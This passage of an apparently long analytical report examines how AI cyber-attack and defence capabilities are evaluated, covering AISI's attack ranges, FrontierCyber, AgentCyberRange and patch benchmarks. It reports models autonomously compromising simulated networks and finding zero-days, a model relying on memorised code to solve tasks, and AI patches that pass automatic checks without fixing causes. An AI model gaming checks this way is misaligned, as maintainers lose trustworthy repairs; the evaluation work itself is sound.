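No suite could fill the whole grid well. Seven layers, three task levels and three roles make 63 combinations, so with ten tasks in each and five attempts per task, every model would need 3,150 runs. Zhuo and colleagues suggest choosing tasks by collecting real attacks, reducing each to a playbook, and building several versions of the systems it involves. This seems better than giving every layer the same number of tasks, because an attack on the manufacturer might pass through the website, the password server and the network without touching firmware. If the manufacturer kept its designs in the cloud, the missing cloud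 tests would matter much more.

### Two models on three suites

Irregular's September 2026 comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of test matters. The first three rows below come from the company's 22 short tasks, and the last comes from FrontierCyber, which uses real products.

| Test | Astra | Sol | What this test alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 100% | 94% | A small gain, with no room to measure a larger one |
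| Finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% | A clear gain, again up to the limit of the test |
| Evasion | 52% | 51% | No progress |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | 27% | Success more than doubled |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | About 2.5 times as many successes |

A company deciding whether Astra needed stricter safeguards than Sol could have answered "barely", "no" or "clearly", depending on which row it saw. The rows are consistent because gains in reliability compound over a long attack. In a ten-step scenario with no retries, raising the success rate per step from about 88% to 95% would raise overall success from 27% to 59%. Real scenarios do allow retries, so this is only an illustration. Better evasion probably contributed little to the increase.

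### A profile or a single number

An average of these results depends heavily on what counts as one test. Weighting the five rows equally gives 69.8 for Astra and 54.4 for Sol, a lead of 15.4 points. Averaging the short tasks first, so that each of the three suites has equal weight, gives 60.4 and 39.6, a lead of 20.8 points. Pooling all the individual tasks would give FrontierCyber about 88% of the weight because it has the most challenges. In CAIBench, pooling would give the quiz questions about 99% of the weight.

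Even with agreed weights, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one model scores 90 on breaking in, 90 on moving through the network and 30 on evasion, while another scores 70 on all three. Both have a mean of 70. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 62 for the uneven model and 70 for the even one. It penalises weak spots, but sometimes too severely, since a single zero makes the result zero.

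Which model is more dangerous depends on how the skills combine. If an attack needs all three and the scores are independent chances of success, the uneven model succeeds about 24% of the time and the even one about 34%. If the scores are instead for three alternative routes, the uneven model succeeds 99% of the time and the even one 97%. An attack tree shows which calculation applies, because it separates steps that are all required from steps that are alternatives. For a defender, the lowest score may matter most, since an attacker can choose the weakest layer.

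This is a strong argument for publishing a separate score for each combination that the suite tests. A single figure for GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models, for example, would have hidden that the lag was larger on AISI's long attack than on the puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found the model strongest on short tasks.

A single number, though, is easier to follow over time and to use in a rule fixed in advance. It can also be less noisy than the separate parts of a profile, some of which may rest on only a few tasks. He and colleagues point out that detailed scoring takes more work and makes systems harder to compare, which helps explain why most benchmarks still report a simple completion rate.

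Profiles also let developers emphasise the results that flatter them. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues promise a "unified evaluation score" but publish a chart with five axes, including privacy, where alias1 leads. They excluded other companies' general models from the privacy comparison, saying that the providers do not guarantee privacy under European law. As a result, alias1 was compared only with an older model from the same company and one commercial product.

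Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that security benchmarks work like a consumer price index, with a representative "basket" of tasks that changes as real systems change. Statisticians publish the overall price index alongside its components, which they weight by what people buy. A security suite could likewise publish an overall score alongside its component scores, with weights based on how often real attacks use each route and fixed before anyone sees the scores. A manufacturer and a power company would still need different weights.

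However, no set of weights suits a danger threshold. A model that meets either of OpenAI's two conditions reaches the Critical level, so a low score on one cannot offset a high score on the other.

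## How can a complete attack on a network be measured?

AISI at first adapted public puzzles for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

### How testers build a range

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, shows the choices that designers have to make. The network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with a network connection but no login credentials, and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the skills the attack requires, including surveying the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering.

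The attacker's starting position determines what a success means. At the manufacturer, the equivalent would be an attacker who had already plugged a laptop into a network socket in the office. A high score from that position would show how much damage an intruder could do, but not how easily one could get in.

The goal has to be something a program can check, such as a particular record from the database. AISI would have learned little from a pass-or-fail goal while every model was failing, so it also divided the route into 32 steps and grouped them into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. The scorer gives credit for each milestone the model reaches. The steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done half the work. The designers also have to know the route in advance to set milestones.

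Finally, a test needs a rule for when to end a run. On The Last Ones, the strongest models could use up to 100 million tokens, and the harness condensed the record of earlier work so that a long attempt would fit in the model's memory. Other testers limit the number of actions or the time. Any limit can cut off useful work. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens.

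### Why separate skills do not add up

Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is *p*³². The model finishes about 52% of its attacks at 98% reliability per step, and about 19% at 95%.

Independence, however, describes a real attack poorly, because agents can retry failed steps. If a model completes a step 80% of the time and can try three times, its chance of passing the step rises to 99.2%, and its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from less than 0.1% to about 77%. Agents can also find another route when one is blocked, which further raises their chance of finishing.

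Other features of an attack can lower its chance of success. The retry calculation assumes that each attempt might fail for a new reason, but a model that cannot understand a particular program may fail on the third try for the same reason as on the first. One such gap could stop most runs at the same place. An early mistake, such as locking an account, can also make later steps impossible, although an early success, such as finding an administrator's password, can make several of them easy.

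The overall success rate of an attack doesn't show where a model fails. A model that completes each of 32 steps 98% of the time finishes the whole attack about 52% of the time, and so does a model that is perfect at 31 steps but fails the other one almost half the time. The first model needs to become slightly more reliable at every step, while the second needs one missing skill. To tell them apart, testers have to record where each run stopped.

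### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on The Last Ones and on a second range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had yet finished either range. The oldest models soon stopped making progress on The Last Ones. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows GPT-4o levelling off early, while newer models climbed steeply after their first million tokens. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the NCSC said that month that the best public models had gone, over 18 months, from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it.

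Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It did so in three of its ten runs in April and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The average can also be used to roughly check the independence calculation. If Mythos Preview had the same chance of failing at every step, a 30% success rate would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and its failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The average implies that its seven failed runs actually lasted nearly 18 steps on average. This suggests that the model handled the early part of the attack reliably and met its main obstacles later, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

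By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI reported that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, while GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. With so few runs, chance could explain much of that difference. Cooling Tower gave stronger evidence of progress, because the newer checkpoint solved it in three of ten runs after every earlier model had failed. Cooling Tower went unsolved for longer than The Last Ones despite having less than a quarter as many steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

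Open-weight models have since made progress on the same kind of attack. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed models at cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* nevertheless concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into a weakly defended company network.

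AISI warned in April that undefended ranges like these would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It started building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, much like the manufacturer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the simulated network has three Active Directory forests, one each for ordinary business, network management, and research and development. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and permissions, so an administrator of one does not automatically control another. The network also has central login, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for and blocks malicious activity on each machine).

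Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the designers planted no route to the goal, and that the NCSC, which helped review the security architecture, found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

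The goal was to control the Windows machines in the research domain. To prove it, a model had to recover the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows can accept this kind of hash in place of the password. Because the proof was a specific hash, AISI could mark the result automatically without knowing how a model would get it. Mathur reports that AISI kept the internet switched off.

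AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The success rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, though it would not be surprising for a model that fails one run in ten to succeed twelve times in a row. Time and cost still distinguish them, and GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast.

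The models' method is as important as their success rate. They studied network protocols, Windows internals and cryptography, and combined what they learned on different machines. AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the models have advanced, because a model has less reason to do original research on a range with a planted route. Sol's failure to solve the same problem is better evidence.

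### Which claims survive the caveats

The most damaging caveat is that a mistake in the router's settings let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network. AISI meant them to break into outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that check logins) directly from their own machine. The result is therefore no evidence that either model can get into such a network from outside.

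The mistake also weakens the claim that the network had no known route. The NCSC reviewed the design, but the error was in the network as AISI built it, and AISI did not catch it in its own checks. The comparison between models is more reliable. If Sol had the same unintended access, the error cannot explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded.

AISI also turned off virtualisation-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on simulated machines running inside other simulated machines. This disabled Credential Guard, a feature that makes login secrets harder to steal. The goal was a login secret and the attack crossed several machines, so these protections might have blocked some routes of attack. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, but the models had no internet access and could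 not look up recently published flaws.

Testing the models with their safeguards switched off still shows what they can do, but it is a less reliable guide to what criminals will do with them, because anyone using the public version would have to get past the safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring.

Because there was no security team, the results can't support any claim about stealth. The median runs lasted 15 and 43 hours, which might have given a team time to respond. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

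Starting with a connection to internal systems but no password, both Astra models repeatedly found their own way through a small Windows network with strong but incomplete protection, and took control of its most sensitive part. This does not show that AI can break into a hardened company, but it is a large advance on finishing The Last Ones, where the designers had planted the necessary flaws.

AISI's test may also understate what the models can do. AISI said a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

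In the NCSC's companion post, Haigh called the result a significant step up and said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The test alone cannot establish this because of the starting position, but Haigh's judgement also rests on what the NCSC knows about real organisations' security practices. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months.

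The next version will have stronger network isolation and separate outside and inside starting positions, which should correct the mistake and also show which defences are stopping the model. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs from inside and 30% from outside. If breaking in leaves it in roughly the same position as the inside start, it gets in about a third of the time, and the manufacturer would gain most by strengthening its outer defences. If both rates were 30%, the model would be getting in nearly every time, and the internal defences would be stopping most attacks. The outside score is the same in both cases, so it could not distinguish them on its own.

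### AgentCyberRange

AISI keeps its ranges private, so other researchers cannot rerun the tests or look for errors like the one in the router. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative, published in June with its environments and testing software. The first of its two parts contains 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, of which 18 were zero-days, 56 were publicly known and 36 were planted. The second contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines.

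Only 43 of those machines belong to an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, so the agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking. In some networks, machines restart during the test, which cuts off an agent that has not prepared a way back in, and antivirus software blocks common attack programs. Some networks have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

The agent begins at an exposed entry point and tries to take over as many machines as possible. It proves each success by leaving a marker file on the machine, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights. For web flaws, a program checks first that the attack had a real effect, such as reading a random string from the database, and then that the agent used the flaw on the benchmark's list.

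Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task and no hints:

| Model and harness | Web flaws exploited, average | Machines taken over, average | Machines taken over in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
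| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

These percentages are not comparable with AISI's. GPT-5.5's three successes out of ten on The Last Ones were complete attacks. Its 31.7% here appears to be the share of individual machines it took over in an average attempt, about 13 out of 41, a total that fits the reported percentages. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 attempts from Opus 4.7's score because it refused to continue.

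The benchmark can also give agents hints, which help to show why they fail. When GPT-5.5 was told which web addresses were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each one had, its success rate doubled to 33.0%. For most agents, the addresses made more difference than the type of flaw, so much of the difficulty was evidently in finding the right part of an application. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

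On the company networks, a map gave several agents little help. Specific information about the flaws raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%, which still left more than half of the machines untouched. In one failed case, the agents broke into a company wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that led to the next system. A specialised penetration-testing agent failed there too. Separate puzzles would not reveal this weakness, because the agents could break into the wiki but failed to see what it was useful for.

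Each attempt on a network ended after 500 actions or two hours, which may have hidden some of the models' ability. GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy took more than five hours, so none of its twelve successful attempts would have finished within a two-hour limit. If newer models succeed by working for longer, AgentCyberRange will need a longer limit to measure the improvement.

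Automatic scoring can also miss valid work. GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, but the flaw was not on the benchmark's list. The researchers had to confirm it by hand and report it separately from the score.

AgentCyberRange's openness also makes contamination harder to rule out. It would be sensible to let many researchers compare methods on open ranges, and to use private ranges to check whether high scores carry over to an unfamiliar network.

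### What ranges leave out

The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, so most of its machines probably matter to the attack. At the manufacturer, an intruder would find hundreds of laptops, printers and servers, few of them useful to the attack. AgentCyberRange uses decoys to reproduce some of the difficulty of finding the useful ones. The decoys seem to make the attack harder, because agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

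Zero Energy also has no employees who might click on a malicious link, reuse a password or leave a confidential file in a shared folder, or who might notice that their computer is behaving strangely. AgentCyberRange excludes phishing and other forms of social engineering, which are common ways into real companies.

Cloud services are another gap. Zero Energy runs entirely on simulated local machines, which AISI acknowledged is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud login systems and outside providers. AgentCyberRange doesn't test attacks on cloud permissions either, and it omits the Windows domains that Zero Energy focuses on. Success on both wouldn't show whether a model could attack a manufacturer that kept its email and accounts in the cloud.

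Some of these omissions make a range harder. Zero Energy is easier without a security team, but it also lacks the forgotten servers and outdated software that accumulate in a real company, and these often give an attacker an easier route than anything in a newly built network. A range score could therefore overstate or understate how often the model would succeed against real organisations.

Testers could measure the effect of each omission by changing one feature at a time. They might run the same model on Zero Energy as it stands, then with one neglected server, then with a hundred decoy machines, and then with Credential Guard switched on. From the differences in results, a company could learn which of its own features matter most, and AISI could learn which ones its next range most needs.

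## How can a test be scored when nobody knows the answer in advance?

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy tests whether a model can find a route into a network where nobody planted one. Two models succeeded, which showed that a route existed. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether they had missed a route or whether none existed. The same uncertainty arises whenever a model fails a challenge in Irregular's FrontierCyber, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the challenges.

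### Planted flaws and real targets

A planted vulnerability avoids this problem, because the designers know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes the suite's design, points out that the hardest flaw a model exploits suggests a minimum for its skill, and the easiest one it misses suggests a maximum.

Knowing that a flaw exists also helps the model, which can safely keep trying. *PACEbench* (2025) calls this pitfall the "assumption of guilt".

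Planted flaws can also be too easy to spot. Designers often put them in open-source code, which the model may remember in its original form, so any difference from that version points to the flaw. In Irregular's review of successful runs by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on such tasks, code reconstructed from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of the runs, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the model might have solved many of these tasks anyway. Using private code removes the advantage of memory, but switching off the internet doesn't. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test built from 19 privately developed programs. Private code didn't prevent saturation, as Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

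Using real targets makes a success more convincing, but a failure is harder to interpret because the target may have had no flaw the model could use. Suppose half the targets have a flaw that the model could reach from its starting position, and the model finds such a flaw half the time, so it succeeds on 25% of the targets. When it fails, there is a one in three chance that the target had a usable flaw. A perfect model would also score 25% if only a quarter of the targets had usable flaws, so a tester couldn't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

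A stronger model can later show that some of the challenges a weaker model failed were solvable. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Even if Astra solved everything that Sol did, it also solved 52 challenges that Sol failed, so at least 52 of Sol's 192 failures were on solvable challenges. That leaves between 106 and 140 challenges that neither model solved, and nobody yet knows how many of those have a solution.

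Testers could skip benchmarks and let models hunt for zero-days in the software people use. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, argues for long, real-world tasks in general, on the grounds that benchmark scores mix the ability under test with quirks of the test environment. It accepts that real-world tests also have limits that nobody can fully overcome. Irregular objects that the results of zero-day hunting depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck, so they are hard to compare across models.

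### How FrontierCyber works

FrontierCyber uses real systems but fixes the conditions of each run. Irregular spent six months building it and published the design in June 2026. Each challenge has an environment, an objective and a configuration.

The environment is a real phone, router, database or piece of software, set up much as people use it. An image library, for example, runs inside a service that processes files. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading someone's contacts or keeping control of a device after it restarts. The configuration fixes the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the model starts inside a phone app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder by any route it chooses. Irregular resets the devices between runs so that every model starts from the same position.

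Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular predicts how hard it will be. It considers:

- the programming language, and how much of the code the model can read;
- how closely other people have examined the system, and how often they have found flaws in it;
- the system's complexity and the strength of its protections;
- the model's starting privileges and the interfaces it can use;
- the number of steps that an attack would probably need.

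For a phone or other device, Irregular first scores the nearest comparable software, such as a browser if the attack starts from a web page. It then multiplies that score by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. The result places the challenge in one of four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite). In an earlier challenge set, Irregular could define Medium by the work involved, such as combining several flaws, but it can't define FrontierCyber's bands that way because the challenges have no known solutions.

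Irregular also places markers in the environment to reveal partial progress. Some are canary strings, unique pieces of text that a model could read only by getting past a protection. For example, a phone's browser should not have access to the list of other apps on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

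A full solution needs objective proof, usually a hidden flag that appears only when the model achieves the goal. Human experts judge partial results that a program cannot score. An AI scoring agent helps them by reading the records of each run and applying criteria based on examples that experts have already graded, but it cannot replace the objective proof.

### Do the difficulty bands predict success?

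Irregular published these success rates for the two OpenAI models:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

If the predictions were accurate, success rates should fall as the bands get harder. Sol's instead rises slightly from Easy to Hard. Astra's falls by more than half from Easy to Medium, then rises again. Irregular doesn't comment on this pattern, so what follows is an interpretation of its figures.

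Chance could easily explain Sol's results. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the published totals imply that the Easy band has between 35 and 49 challenges and that Sol solved five to seven of them. One more success would have raised its Easy score to 16% or 17%, above its Medium score. Chance could also explain Astra's rise from Medium to Hard. If the two bands were equally hard, a gap of nine points or more would appear in about one of every four or five comparisons. Astra's drop from Easy to Medium is much too large to be explained by chance, so the predictions did identify a group of targets that were easier for Astra.

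The predictions may also reflect what is hard for people rather than for models. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes Irregular's factors as ones "a security engineer weighs by instinct". Code that is tedious for a person to read, for example, may be much easier for a model.

A larger, more complex system takes longer to understand, which raises its predicted difficulty, but it may also contain more flaws. If 60% of Medium targets and 80% of Hard targets had a usable flaw, a model that found half of the usable flaws in each band would score 30% on Medium and 40% on Hard, close to Astra's results.

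The mix of challenges in each band could also affect the results. FrontierCyber includes some older software versions with known flaws, where the model only has to work out how to exploit them. If many of these challenges were in the Hard band, they would raise its success rate. Irregular labels them within the suite but does not report their results separately. Irregular also combines environments with different objectives, so a single zero-day might solve several challenges.

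The two zero scores on the Elite challenges are weaker evidence than they seem. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Sol would still have had about a 27% chance of failing all seven, and Astra about a 3% chance. Astra's score therefore suggests that the Elite band is harder, but Sol's is little evidence either way. Some Elite targets may also have no usable flaw.

Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty it can reach. Both models reached Hard, so they are equally capable by that definition, even though Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. The totals are the better comparison because both models faced the same 226 challenges, and errors in predicted difficulty don't affect how many each one solved.

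Irregular plans to correct its predictions using the solutions that models find. This could make the difficulty bands more useful, but also circular. If Irregular moved every challenge that models often solved into the Easy band, success rates would fall with difficulty because of how the challenges were sorted. It would be better to sort the challenges using one group of models and check the order on another.

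### What partial credit should reward

Partial credit matters most when a model solves nothing. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of GLM-5.3, solved no FrontierCyber challenges, but Irregular reported that the model inspected source code, built its own tools, tested permissions and investigated odd behaviour. A model could do all of this on a target with no flaws, so the description gives little idea of how close GLM-5.2 came to solving one.

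Credit should therefore depend on what the attacker can now do that it could not before, such as reading a protected value or reaching a closed part of the network. Irregular's markers record this kind of progress. Irregular also gives credit for identifying a viable place to attack, which is harder to justify because nobody knows which places on an open-ended target are viable until someone succeeds.

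Adding up partial credit can hide the most important result, which is whether a model ran its own code. On ExploitBench, a model that exploits a flaw to run its own code earns full credit for all 16 steps on that flaw. A model that does this on half the flaws and completes no steps on the rest scores 50%, the same as a much less dangerous model that completes eight steps on every flaw but never runs its own code. ExploitBench also pools the steps from five attempts, so a model can earn credit for a combination of steps that it never completed in any single attempt.

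*ExploitGym* (2026), which also tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits, gives no partial credit, so a model that stops one step short scores the same as one that never started. *CyberBinGym* (2026) scores finding a flaw and exploiting it separately. Its tasks supply a vulnerable program and a repaired version, both without source code. Separate scores seem best for open-ended tests too. The main result would be the number of goals achieved, and verified partial progress would be reported separately.

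A model may also find a real flaw that is useless for the goal. According to Irregular, the faulty code may not run in the owner's configuration, the attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a useful attack. For example, the manufacturer's web server might have a vulnerable image library installed even though the website accepts no images. A model that found this flaw would be no closer to stealing the designs, so it should earn no credit towards that goal.

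The discovery still has value, because another company's website may use the same library to process images. Testers should record it separately, as Liu and colleagues did with the zero-day in ComfyUI. If such finds counted towards the main score, a model that collected dozens of harmless flaws could outscore one that broke in.

### When graders disagree

In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another known flaw in the same software and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code, but OpenAI cites the case as a sign that memory may have inflated Astra's score. ExploitGym would reject the solution, because an AI judge in its grader checks whether the model used the intended flaw. FrontierCyber has no intended flaw, so an unexpected route is legitimate, but a grader would still have to decide whether the model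 discovered the flaw it used or remembered it.

Automatic graders can also be wrong. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find 183 flaws in the parts of browsers that run programs on web pages. Its public grader runs the model's attack on several versions of the software to identify which flaw it uses. OpenAI found that this method could not always identify the flaw accurately, so it added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the attack. A correction like this could change the score of an unchanged model.

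Partial results leave more room for disagreement because scoring them depends more on judgement. Irregular checks its scoring agent against expert grades but doesn't report how often the experts agree with one another. Even that figure could overstate their consistency, because experts would agree on some runs by chance. If two experts each gave credit to 80% of runs, chosen at random, they would agree on 68% of all runs. Actual agreement of 80% would be only 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. That gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.38, on a standard scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

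### Why each result needs a date

The companies behind FrontierCyber's targets keep changing them. An update may remove a flaw, or a researcher may publish one that nobody knew about when the challenge was designed. A model that solves the challenge afterwards may only be using public information.

Irregular deals with this by tying each evaluation to a snapshot, a dated record of the challenges, software versions, starting conditions and scoring rules. It warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, even on the same snapshot, because flaws in the software may have become public in between.

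Irregular tested Sol and Astra on the same snapshot, but its results don't give the dates of the two sets of runs. If Astra was tested later, it might have had an advantage from newly published flaws. Any advantage was probably small, because OpenAI reports that Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, so Astra could have known about those flaws only from its training data.

The safest way to compare a new model with an older one is to run the older one again alongside it. This costs more than reusing the old score, but the old score isn't an adequate substitute. Testers could also keep an outdated version of the target, but once its flaws are public, the test measures how well a model exploits known flaws rather than how well it finds new ones.

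### Results that outsiders cannot check

During the FrontierCyber tests, Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system that could let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it and reach its data. Astra also found a flaw on an up-to-date phone that let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is following responsible disclosure for these flaws, which means telling each maker privately and withholding the details while the maker prepares a fix.

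Withholding the details protects users but prevents other researchers from checking the results. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has the same problem. Astra solved ten of the benchmark's 22 challenges and Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so OpenAI does not name the affected software.

The backlog can be large. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a public register of flaws linked from the model's launch announcement. On 18 August 2026 it listed 2,436 findings, of which only 53 had been disclosed. The total is also weak evidence of what the model can do, because the register combines submissions from several organisations, and one security company had supplied 56% of them.

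Disclosing a flaw also means the test can't be repeated under the same conditions. A team trying to reproduce Astra's result a year later would find the flaw either fixed or already known.

A body such as AISI could rerun some challenges in private before the makers release fixes. Testers could also publish a cryptographic hash of each vulnerability report on the day of the run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. When the testers later released the report, anyone could use the hash to check that they had not altered it. The hash wouldn't prove that the attack had worked, so outsiders would still need the maker's confirmation or a copy of the vulnerable version to test.

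## How can defensive work be measured?

An attack test can check whether the attacker gained something, such as a flag or a password hash. A successful defence often looks the same as no attack at all. A defence test therefore has to supply a flaw or an intruder and then check what the defender does about it.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* groups the work that AI could speed up into three categories: hardening, detection and investigation, and mitigation and response. Detection and investigation need separate tests, because noticing an attack and explaining it have different correct answers.

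| Task | Correct result | How to pass a weak test without doing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | The attack and its variants fail, the software still works, and the cause is gone | Block the one input the test uses, or remove the feature |
| Detecting attacks in logs | Most malicious events flagged, and few harmless ones | Flag everything if only misses count, or nothing if the score is overall accuracy |
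| Investigating an incident | An account of what the attacker did, with evidence for each claim | Remember a published answer, or write a plausible story |
| Containing an incident | The attacker has no way back in and normal work continues | Disconnect everything |

### What counts as a repair

A patch has to stop the attack, keep the software working and address the cause. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. A function that builds lists of numbers crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the rule for handling mixed inputs. A cruder patch checks the inputs just before the crash and rejects mixtures. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the cruder one also rejects a number paired with a digit stored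 as text. PHP is supposed to accept that pair, and a website that relied on it would break.

A patch can also stop a crash without fixing its cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to bundle a long list of values, and another component crashed when it tried to read the missing bundle. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported crash. But the compiler still made the same mistake, and a similar operation elsewhere could still crash the program.

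Automatic tests can't prove that a patch has removed the cause of a vulnerability. Running many variants of the attack gives indirect evidence, and experts can also read the code.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and repair flaws on their own. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source software written in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, counts 48 scored challenges containing 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of these by hand to avoid contamination.

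The points reflected how much time a result would save a software maintainer. A working patch earned three to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. A system could gain up to seven points for linking related findings correctly, or lose up to seven for linking them wrongly. Early submissions earned more. Inaccurate systems lost part of their score on each challenge, for example 6% if they were right half the time and 13% if they were right 40% of the time.

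Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccuracy. Much of the winner's lead came from staying online. The other two systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which system could run unattended for six days than of which was best at repairing software.

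A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about repair. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the inputs that triggered each of the 63 flaws, then had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks | Patches that experts rejected | Flaws correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 31 |

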